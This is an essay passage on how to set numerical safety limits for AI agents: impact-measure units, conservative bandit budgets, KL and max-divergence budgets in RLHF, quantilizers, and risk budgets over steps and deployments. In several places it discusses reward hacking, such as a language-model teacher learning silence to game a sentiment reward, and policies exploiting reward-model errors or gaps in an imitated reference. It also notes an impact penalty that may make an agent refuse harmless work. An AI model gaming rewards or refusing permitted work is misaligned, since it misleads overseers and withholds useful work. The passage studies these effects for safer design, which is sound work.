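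Such an error becomes more likely the longer the agent runs. If one measurement in a million is this far off and the agent takes 50 per step, the first such error will occur after about 20,000 steps on average. TurnTrout acknowledged that small denominators are generally a bad idea in a utility function, but thought they would be fine here. That may be true for an agent that calculates its impacts exactly, but it is much less plausible for one that learns them from experience.

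Ordinary changes of state can cause a milder version of the problem. If the robot recorded its unit with a full battery, and all impacts later rise fivefold as the battery runs down, the penalty for crossing the room becomes 0.03. The unit stays at 0.002, so the scaled penalty is 3 and the robot won't cross until it is recharged.

An agent that freezes is safe, but an operator may raise N to get it moving again. After the faulty measurement, N would have to be 10,000 to restore the old allowance. If someone later cleared the stored minimum and the unit went back to 0.002, the allowance would become 20. No action has a penalty above 1, so the limit would no longer exclude anything. Discarding the faulty measurement would be better than raising N.

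A designer could also replace the minimum with a low percentile of past estimates, or set a floor for the unit. A percentile tolerates a few bad measurements, but an agent that can inflate many later estimates could gradually raise it. A floor doesn't have this weakness, but the designer has to choose its value, which brings back the kind of arbitrary number the paperclip was meant to replace.

### Objections about usefulness

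The same commenter who questioned the first safeguard doubted that the agent could do anything useful. People might fully accept the paperclip device, while every other action made them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Shutdown reduces every attainable utility to zero, so even a small change in its probability counts as a substantial impact. If the agent could fully attain all its auxiliary goals, an action that raised the chance of shutdown by one percentage point would have a penalty of 0.01. With a unit of 0.002 and N = 5, that penalty alone would use up the whole budget.

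TurnTrout conceded that this might be true. One reply was that actions people approve of barely change the chance of shutdown, so the effect would be smaller for them and the agent would lean towards behaving acceptably. The commenter was partly persuaded, but pointed out that the measure would then depend on human values, which it was supposed to avoid. The measure's sensitivity to shutdown may make the agent refuse harmless work, but it is also why the agent leaves its off-switch alone, which is the proposal's main attraction.

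TurnTrout later reported tentatively finding a version of the long-term penalty that removes this noise. It was also meant to fix a problem with action length. In the original, splitting an action into smaller steps can raise its total penalty but never lower it, while making a paperclip remains a single action. For example, if lifting a box changes attainable utility by 0.004 and putting it down reverses the change, the penalty is zero when the robot treats the whole movement as one action, but 0.008, or four paperclips, when it treats it as two. A value of N chosen for one step length may therefore be much too strict for another. Another commenter observed that long steps have the opposite problem, because a dangerous gain and a dangerous loss within a single action can cancel out.

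The commenter also suspected, more broadly, that no impact measure could avoid depending on human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful. As an example, the commenter noted that a penalty of 1.01 on everything except the no-op would satisfy all but one of the properties TurnTrout wanted from an impact measure, but would produce an agent that never acts. TurnTrout thought it was too early to draw the broader conclusion after two months' work by one person, and expected the proposed measure to be easy to relax. The refusal theorem can't settle this disagreement because it shows that the agent will reject large impacts, but not that any useful plan has a small one.

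### How many paperclips are safe

Even a perfectly stable unit doesn't determine N. Suppose the least impactful catastrophe the warehouse robot could cause has a penalty of 0.02. With a unit of 0.002, N must be below 10 to rule it out. If that catastrophe has a penalty of 0.5 instead, any N below 250 will do. The paperclip has the same impact in both cases, so the designer can't find out which one applies by measuring it. The measurement shows only that one paperclip's worth of impact can be harmless.

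Changes of the same size can also differ greatly in value. When a commenter objected that the agent would not be allowed to stop a natural disaster, TurnTrout answered that this is a high-impact job, unsuitable for a low-impact agent. The commenter then argued that even warning people about a disaster would require an allowance large enough to let the agent cause one. Nobody would consider warning of a disaster and causing one equally acceptable. Keeping low-impact agents away from such jobs is a coherent position, but it means that N limits the size of the changes an agent makes, whether they are good or bad.

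The same N also lets a more capable agent accomplish more. TurnTrout considered an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Because the agent keeps re-estimating the unit, its budget should stay roughly the same, but it might make several times as many paperclips by using that budget more efficiently. Similarly, a simple warehouse robot might need three units to sort one shelf, while a better planner sorts ten with the same three. This is welcome when the task is sorting shelves, but if the task utility is wrong, the better planner also gets further towards the wrong goal within the same limit. An N that was safe for one version of an agent may therefore not be safe for the next.

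An agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe could reverse any effect, so making a paperclip would have no impact. The unit would then be zero, and the agent would do nothing. TurnTrout counted this as passing a test for impact measures, but called the result trivial and unrepresentative of how such agents would generally behave.

### Limits relative to a known policy

A designer can instead compare the agent with a whole policy that is already in use. Research on safe learning has done this for about a decade, mostly by limiting how far the agent's reward may fall below the known policy's. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They model this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options,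 called arms, and sees only the reward from the arm it picked. One arm is the current website. If its average reward is μ₀ per round, the agent's expected total reward after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α = 0.1 for the company.

The agent's budget is the amount by which it is above this line. Each round on the default arm adds αμ₀ to the budget, and a poor arm reduces it. If μ₀ = 0.5, a default round adds 0.05. An untried arm might give no reward, in which case one round on it would reduce the budget by 0.45. The agent therefore has to play the default nine times before it can safely try something new. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, makes a pessimistic estimate each round of what the budget would be after trying the most promising arm, and plays the default if the estimate is below zero. The designer sets in advance the probability that the agent never breaks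 the limit. A simpler method builds up the budget first and then explores freely, but it multiplies the reward lost while learning by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example. Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount to that loss.

Most people find a percentage of a known policy's reward easier to interpret than a number of paperclips. If a company has survived months in which revenue dipped by 10%, it has some evidence that it can survive another. The known policy also has a track record. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which extends the idea to a company strategy that responds to each customer, first treats the strategy's expected reward as known, then drops that assumption. It also warns that data from the existing strategy may be informative only about a limited range of actions, so a company may know exactly what its current website earns but have little idea how a very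 different one would perform.

Like AUP's total-utility scale, a budget set as a fraction of a baseline depends on any constant the designer adds to the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward raises μ₀ from 0.5 to 1.5 and the permitted shortfall from 0.05 to 0.15 per round, although nothing about the arms has changed. Revenue avoids this problem because zero revenue has a fixed meaning, as do zero broken items and zero collisions.

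Later papers differ on whether the agent may save unused budget. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes playing the baseline to build up a budget for later exploration. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead requires each round's reward to reach 1 − α of the baseline's, so surplus from earlier rounds doesn't count. With α = 0.1, an agent that may save could play the baseline for 9,000 rounds and then get no reward for 1,000. That may be tolerable for website revenue, but few people would accept the equivalent for injuries or broken racking. A designer who adapts these methods to limit harm should probably use the per-round rule, or at least cap how much the agent can save.

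*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) is stricter in another way, because it applies the limit to the reward the agent actually receives on each run, whereas earlier work usually limited the expected reward. An agent that stays within its limit in expectation can still break it on an unlucky run, so a company that has to pay its staff this month will care more about the actual reward.

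In reinforcement learning, actions also have lasting effects, so returning to the baseline is a less reliable remedy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget immediately, because the agent may already be in a bad state. A robot that has blocked an aisle with a fallen rack can't recover its performance just by following its old routine, which assumed a clear aisle. The agent therefore has to be more careful before it departs from the baseline, as well as quick to return to it.

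A designer could apply the same approach to costs. If the human crew breaks 20 items a month, the robot's limit might be 110% of that, or 22. The known policy must have a nonzero cost, because 110% of zero is zero. This rules out the no-op as the reference for AUP, since its measured impact is always zero. It would be better to measure the impact of the crew's ordinary working day in paperclips and use that to set N. If the crew's day came to 40 units, the designer would know that people already accept 40 units of that kind of change. The robot might still use its 40 units in a way the crew never would, for example by moving one load-bearing wall instead of several hundred boxes.

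## Setting a divergence budget and converting it into probabilities of harm

A robot with an allowance in paperclips can spend it on something its human colleagues would never do. A divergence budget limits that kind of departure directly. The reference policy π₀ might be an imitation of the crew, or a language model as it was before reinforcement learning. If π is the trained policy, its KL divergence from π₀ is

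KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where y runs over everything the agent might do. The order of the two policies matters. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, this order gives a large value when the new policy often does what the reference policy would rarely do.

### Per token, per response and per episode

Most experience with divergence budgets comes from language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so engineers sample responses from the trained model and, for each token, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Adding these logarithms over a response gives an estimate of its divergence, and adding the estimates for all the responses in an episode gives an estimate for the episode.

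The same divergence per token therefore adds up to very different totals over different spans. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 0.24 nats over 24 tokens, 10 nats over a 1,000-token response and 500 nats over a conversation with 50 such responses. The span also changes the size of a KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trainers usually spread this penalty across tokens but give the reward once, at the end. At 0.01 nats per token and a penalty weight of 0.1, the total penalty is 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 1 for a 1,000-token answer, so it can favour short answers.

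Small departures at each step can add up to a complete change in behaviour. Suppose a reference policy turns a robot left or right with equal probability at each of 20 crossings. The robot follows any particular route about once in a million runs. A policy that always follows one of these routes departs from the reference by 0.69 nats at each crossing and by 13.9 nats over the run.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The teacher had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply scored a safe 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came early, when the teacher switched to silence. After a few empty turns, the reference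 model also gave further empty turns a high probability, so staying silent used little more of the budget.

When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat budget and became more frequent under the 20-nat budget. The researchers advise practitioners to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

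### Holding training to a target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 against a reward model, a network that predicts which of several texts people would prefer. They subtracted λ times the KL divergence from the reward. (Papers on language models usually write β for this weight.) Runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore fixed a target divergence and let a controller adjust λ:

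e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new λ = λ × (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 10.5, the relative error e is 0.05 and λ rises by 0.5%. If the divergence is 15 nats, e is 0.5, which the cut-off reduces to 0.2, and λ rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, λ doubles in 35 updates. When the divergence is below the target, λ falls and the policy can diverge further.

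The controller in effect searches for the penalty weight that matches a budget. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the KL penalty as a relaxed version of a hard limit around the reference policy. But the controller reacts only after the policy has moved, so the policy can exceed the budget. In one experiment from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through a run with an adaptive controller because the policy had drifted so far that the KL penalty outweighed the reward.

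Cohen and colleagues had trouble with a constant penalty weight as well. Once their agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a weight large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They instead set a true budget by building a network that takes a KL limit as an input and cannot exceed it, and they raised the limit gradually during training.

The way engineers code the penalty affects how much a given λ restrains the policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compared how strongly different versions push a policy back towards the reference. For a response whose probability has risen from one in a million to 10%, the correct push is proportional to ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The version in GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gives about 1. Another version gives an average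 push of zero, so it doesn't restrain the policy. Two teams with the same λ may therefore restrain their policies very differently, so it is safer to compare their measured divergences.

### How designers choose the number

Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text, in continuations of 24 tokens. For summaries, they used fixed KL weights of 0.1 and 0.03 instead. The human judges rated style, and the KL term partly served to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the targets were judgments about writing quality rather than harm.

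Later work has mostly relied on rules of thumb. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports discarding any run that ended above 20 nats because, in the researchers' experience, such runs produced repetitive text that exploited the reward. Such thresholds may not transfer even within one family of models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that the Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimized at similar divergences.

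Lambert's book still calls a KL limit to a reference model the most popular form of restraint in training from human feedback as of 2026. But *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course describes a move away from target controllers towards a small constant weight, such as 0.05, or no KL term. Many recipes for reasoning models and agents set the weight to zero. GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy. Lambert's team tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out.

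One reason for dropping the KL term is that these runs use a program to check the result, such as whether code passes its tests, and such rewards are much harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model. Another is that long runs with many tool calls tend to fail in a different way, when the policy being updated drifts away from the copy that generated the training data, and newer methods limit that gap instead. This keeps each update reliable, but it doesn't keep the final policy close to a policy the designer trusts. A test suite also doesn't check what else the agent did on the machine, so the case for dropping the KL term is weaker when side effects matter.

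Designers can still log the divergence when its weight is zero. Lambert shows such a run, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes. The log is useful because, as Lambert reports, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's divergence on a new task closely predicts how much it forgets of its old ones (R² = 0.96). They measured KL in the opposite direction, from the original policy to the new one.

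### From nats to the probability of an event

None of these numbers shows how likely a particular harm could become. To find out, a designer can sort every outcome into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't. Merging outcomes into groups can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. So if the event has probability p₀ under the reference policy and p under the trained policy, a budget of b nats implies

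p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)] ≤ b.

The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the worst case. A policy can reach it by raising the event's total probability to p without changing the relative odds of outcomes within each group, so improving the bound requires information beyond b and p₀. There is no simple formula for p, but a few lines of code can compute it.

The table shows the results for an event that happens once in a million episodes under the reference policy. The last column gives the corresponding limit for **max-divergence**, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the trained policy raises the probability of any outcome.

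| Budget per episode (nats) | Highest probability under a KL budget | Highest probability under a max-divergence budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.000101% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 2.30 (ln 10) | 20% | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.82 (ln 1,000,000) | 100% | 100% |

Even a KL budget of 0.01 nats lets the event become almost 1,600 times as likely, rising from about one in a million episodes to 0.16% of them. This is possible because KL averages the log-probability ratio over what the trained policy does, so the event's log ratio of about 7.4 is weighted by only 0.16%. At 10 nats, one of the targets that Ziegler and colleagues used, an event that almost never happened can become more likely than not.

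This worst case occurs only if training makes the event more likely, and rewarding cheerful text does not obviously make most disasters more likely. But a designer who counts on this is relying on the reward rather than the budget for safety.

With KL alone, the designer would need a budget of about 0.000014 nats to keep the probability of the one-in-a-million event from rising above one in 100,000. A max-divergence budget of 2.3 nats gives the same protection.

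### Quantilizers and best-of-N

Under a max-divergence budget of c nats, no outcome can become more than e^c times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The expected amount of any harm can therefore grow by at most the same factor, even if the designer never thought of that harm. If the reference policy breaks 2 items per shift on average, a policy within ln 10 nats of it breaks at most 20 on average.

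A **quantilizer** is an agent designed around this property. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. The agent ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, weighted by its probability in that distribution. With q = 0.1, an action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the agent never picks any other action. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, which is 10 here and 100 with q = 0.01. Taylor showed that no strategy that meets this limit on harm achieves higher expected utility.

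The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If ordinary actions have a large expected harm, ten times that harm may be unacceptable. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that samples from the top tenth of actions at each of six decisions can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. To keep the total factor to 10 over 1,000 decisions, the agent would have to limit the factor at each decision to about 1.0023, or rank whole plans instead of single actions.

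Replacing the reference policy during training has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues mention ProRL, a method that keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model. If the designer allowed a factor of 10 after each of five resets, the factors could multiply to 100,000. KL budgets can't be combined even by multiplying, because two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third and an infinite divergence from each other.

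**Best-of-N sampling**, a common method that comes close to quantilization, draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. An event can occur only if it is among the N samples, so its probability rises at most N-fold. The KL divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) attributes to earlier work. The bound is 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. With N = 60,000, the probability of a one-in-a-million event stays below 6%, although other policies with the same KL divergence could raise it to 76%.

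### Where more divergence stops helping

Even without rare disasters, a larger KL budget eventually makes results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. It labelled pairs of responses, they trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then they optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

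d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at a divergence of α²/(4β²) nats, so halving β makes the best budget four times as large. They had chosen this formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results at 10.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the two methods need different budgets. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

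*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The best budget also depends on how much data trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that a policy within b nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2b) in true reward, whatever its training data. That limit is 2σ for 2 nats and about 4.5σ for 10. They also proved that the gain achievable with M comparisons grows only with √(ln M), so the KL budget should grow with ln M. Doubling the data justifies about 0.7 more nats, and ten times the data about 2.3.

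They tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score followed the predicted curve closely, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted about as well as one in its square root. They tested the height of the peak, not the number of nats needed to reach it, so the evidence for the budget rule is indirect. The rule also gives only the budget's growth rate, so a designer still has to find the best budget at one data size by experiment.

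These curves show how much divergence improves the average response. We can learn little from them about rare events, because budgets of several nats are normal in this work and, according to the table, give almost no protection.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL budget of any size can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They treat the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are rare, but not exponentially rare), some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference policy, while being no more useful than it.

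Suppose the reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. Rewards above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that raises this rate to once in 10,000 gains at least about 100 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0017 nats. Using rarer, larger reward errors gives the same gain for even less divergence. The other 9,999 in every 10,000 responses stay as they were, so the policy is no more useful than before.

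If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility rises without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty, provided that utility has no upper bound. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice.

They tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored unusually highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would require a divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The danger therefore seems remote for these models, but rewards from other sources, such as money earned, could well be heavy-tailed.

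Either a bounded reward or a max-divergence budget removes the problem. If the budget lets probabilities rise by at most a factor of 10, the one-in-a-trillion error could become at most a one-in-100-billion error, which would add about 0.00001 to the average reward if the error yields a reward of a million.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

The reference policy is often a model trained to imitate people. Suppose people never perform some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5% because its training data was too limited to rule it out. A trained policy that also performs the action 0.5% of the time can have zero KL divergence from the model, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

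Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent will seek out such gaps. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns some probability to every computable explanation of the data, and more to simple ones. When something unprecedented happens, this imitator gives some probability to people responding with a simple new pattern of behaviour, and maximizing reward is a simple pattern. A nearly optimal policy therefore exists within a modest KL budget, however well people behaved in the training data. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring and the safe budget grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

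Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system is such an imitator, but their silent teacher shows part of the mechanism. If the reference policy does something with probability p₀, a policy that always does it must be at least ln(1/p₀) nats from the reference. A 10-nat budget therefore allows a policy to always do something only if the reference does it with a probability of at least one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations features a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student. They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from real human behaviour, although it was within 10 nats of the model. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

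One proposal is a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. With high probability, any policy within b nats of this reference is also within b nats of the people's own policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute this reference efficiently for a large model.

### From an event to a budget

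A designer can set a divergence budget by working backwards from the particular harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the warehouse team wants to keep the robot from driving out through the loading dock. The team first defines that event precisely enough to recognize it in a log, and picks a time period, such as one shift.

Next, the team estimates p₀ for that period, using the reference policy that will limit the training. If that policy imitates human drivers, the drivers' clean record is not enough to estimate its p₀. If the harm never occurs in n independent simulated shifts, p₀ could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 30,000 clean shifts give an upper bound of about one in 10,000. The team should use this upper bound as p₀, because a higher p₀ leads to a stricter budget.

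The team then needs a tolerable probability of harm, set through risk budgeting. Suppose it is one in 1,000 per shift. Putting p = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.0001 into the inequality gives a KL budget of 0.0014 nats per shift. The max-divergence budget is ln(p/p₀), or 2.3 nats.

The choice between them has a large effect on usefulness. If rewards are roughly normal under the reference policy, the bound that Aouad and colleagues proved limits the gain from a budget of 0.0014 nats to about 0.05 standard deviations, which is hardly worth training for. The max-divergence budget allows a gain of up to about 2.1 standard deviations. Total variation distance, another common measure, would be a poor substitute because a limit of 0.01 lets any event become one percentage point more likely, even one that the reference policy never produces.

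Max-divergence is harder to enforce, because it covers every outcome, including those that never come up in training. Best-of-10 sampling of whole shifts in simulation would satisfy it. The team could also check each plan before the robot carries it out and, if training has made the plan more than nine times as likely, replace it with a new one from the reference policy. No plan would then be more than ten times as likely as before training. This works only for a lightly trained policy, since most plans from a policy 10 nats from the reference would fail the check. If the team can enforce only a KL budget, it should set that budget from over-optimization curves and limit the event separately.

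## Setting a risk budget over steps, episodes and deployments

The warehouse team derived its divergence limits from a risk budget, a tolerance of one dock accident in 1,000 shifts. To state a risk budget, a team has to name the harm, choose how to summarize it across good and bad shifts, and fix the period it covers.

### Averages, probabilities and worst cases

Suppose the harm is broken stock. In every 100 shifts, the robot breaks nothing in 90, 10 items in each of nine, and 210 items in the one when it topples a rack. The team wants a limit of 5 items per shift, which could mean several things.

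An **expected-cost limit** caps the average. The robot breaks 300 items in 100 shifts, an average of 3 per shift, so it meets a limit of 5. A **chance constraint** caps the probability of breaking more than 5 items in a shift. The robot does so in 10% of shifts, so it fails if the team tolerates only 5%. **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. In the worst 5% of shifts, the robot breaks 210 items once and 10 items four times, an average of 50, which is ten times the limit.

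The choice affects what the team would fix first. The team could improve the robot's grip, which would prevent the 10-item losses, or brace the racks, which would limit losses to 10 items per shift.

| Robot | Average | Shifts with more than 5 broken | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 3 | 10% | 50 |
| Better grip | 2.1 | 1% | 42 |
| Braced racks | 1 | 10% | 10 |

The better grip satisfies the chance constraint, although the robot still topples a rack as often as before. Bracing the racks improves CVaR far more than the better grip does, but it doesn't satisfy the chance constraint.

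*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes the expected-cost limit as the most widely adopted approach. But *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) points out that this limit treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A robot that broke exactly 3 items in every shift would have the same average as the one that topples racks. The paper proposes also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. That helps with long lapses, but a catastrophe that takes a single step would count as a run of one step.

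The names are not fully standard. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses "CVaR" for a limit on the expected excess over the threshold. Measured that way, the original robot's CVaR is (9 × 5 + 205)/100 = 2.5 items per shift, compared with 50 under the usual definition.

They also describe a worst-case limit, which no run may ever exceed. It suits an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. To enforce such limits, their agent keeps track of the cost so far and loses λ times the total cost of any run that exceeds the threshold c. They prove that the agent meets a chance constraint with tolerance α if

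λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ)/(αc),

where Ψ* is the best reward with no limit and Ψ the best reward under the worst-case limit. If these are 10 and 6, c is 5 and α is 5%, a weight of 16 is enough. For a tolerance of 0.1%, the formula asks for 800.

### The unit of cost

An expected-cost limit caps the expected sum of the numbers the cost function returns, so its unit is as arbitrary as theirs. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand incurred a cost whenever it left a cylinder around the straight path to the ball. In one experiment, they changed the cost per violation and scaled the limit to match.

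| Cost per violation | Limit per episode | Violations allowed, ignoring discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 250 | 25 |

All three settings impose the same requirement, and violations fell similarly under each. A limit of 2.5 alone could mean 250 violations per episode at a cost of 0.01 each, or one violation every four episodes at a cost of 10. However, higher costs slowed training, perhaps because the network that predicts costs had to fit larger numbers.

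Counting violations removes the arbitrary multiplier, but the designer still decides what counts as a violation. Jain and colleagues also varied the cylinder's radius from 0.03 to 0.15 while keeping the limit at 25 violations. The agent needed many more samples to learn with the narrowest cylinder. In the speed tasks of *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the agent commits a violation whenever it exceeds half the top speed an unconstrained agent reached in training. This rule makes the task challenging for any robot body, but it isn't based on the speed at which the robot would hurt someone, and a better training algorithm would have raised the speed limit.

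### Where published limits come from

A much-copied limit comes from the paper accompanying OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards and fragile objects. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets the limit at 25 per episode for every constrained agent and gives no reason for the number. Each unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit and episodes last 1,000 steps, so an agent may be unsafe 2.5% of the time. The paper calls the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", and the tasks don't specify one.

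The same limit was much stricter in some tasks than in others. PPO agents trained with a penalty weight that adapted to the limit kept about 35% of an unconstrained agent's reward on the easier tasks and 13% on the harder ones, where hazards are denser.

Tomilin and colleagues keep a default budget of 25 on all eight CRAX tasks, although the tasks measure unsafe behavior differently. Some count unsafe steps, while others use a measure that grows as a foot lands deeper in a hazard zone or the robot rises further above a height limit. The length of a step also varies. A step lasts 0.008 seconds for the simplest robot and 0.05 seconds for a six-legged one, so 25 unsafe steps take 0.2 seconds for the first and 1.25 seconds for the second.

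At the easiest level, PPO stays within the limit on two of the eight tasks even when trained on reward alone, so the limit is not binding for it there. SAC, another standard algorithm, exceeds the limit on one of those two tasks when unconstrained. Whether a budget is binding therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. Tomilin and colleagues also tried limits of 15 and 35. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced the agent's reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

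Some papers restate the limit as a figure per step, but their methods differ. *Safe CoR* (2024) states its Safety Gym limits as 0.025 for one task and 0.02 for another. The first matches 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the episode limit by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, this would turn 25 into 0.25, ten times 0.025, because a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1,000 over an undiscounted episode but only to 100 with that discount factor. A limit of 25 is therefore a fortieth of the maximum in the first case and a quarter in the second.

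Using demonstrations to set the limit is less arbitrary. For one of the methods it compares, *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the limit at 90% of the lowest episode cost among expert trajectories. This bases the limit on observed behaviour, but the lowest cost among 100 demonstrations will usually be lower than the lowest among 10, so collecting more data tightens the limit. The agent must also be more cautious than any of the experts were.

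A shared limit lets researchers compare algorithms, which may be reason enough for a benchmark to use one. But its usefulness for comparison is no evidence that 25 unsafe steps per episode would be acceptable on a real robot. A team that plans to deploy a robot should start with the harm it can tolerate over the whole deployment, then derive limits for each shift and step from that total.

### Dividing risk over time

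Suppose a shift has 1,000 steps and the team tolerates a one-in-1,000 chance of a dock accident per shift. The chance of at least one accident is at most the sum of the chances at each step (the union bound), so a limit of one in a million per step keeps the shift within that tolerance.

The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, and the team doesn't have to divide the risk evenly. It could allow a risk of one in 10,000 on each of ten steps near the dock and none elsewhere. This would be more useful than an even division if the robot has work to do at the dock.

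A small risk per shift can add up to a large risk over a deployment. Over 10,000 shifts, the team should expect ten accidents, and if the shifts are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. The next table shows how much stricter the limits become when the same tolerance covers the whole deployment.

| Period with a total risk of one in 1,000 | Limit per shift | Limit per step | Expected accidents in 10,000 shifts, at most |
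|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 10,000 shifts | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 |

Adding up measured step rates, as the union bound does, can greatly overstate the risk when unsafe steps cluster. Suppose a sensor fails in one shift out of 1,000 and makes the robot unsafe at every step of that shift. The chance of being unsafe at any given step is one in 1,000, so adding up the 1,000 steps in a shift gives a bound of 100%, but the true chance of an unsafe shift is one in 1,000. Dividing a budget among steps is always safe, because the union bound never understates the risk.

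Episodes are also an unreliable unit of time if their length can change. If a better planner finishes each episode in half the time, a per-episode limit lets it have twice as many accidents per hour.

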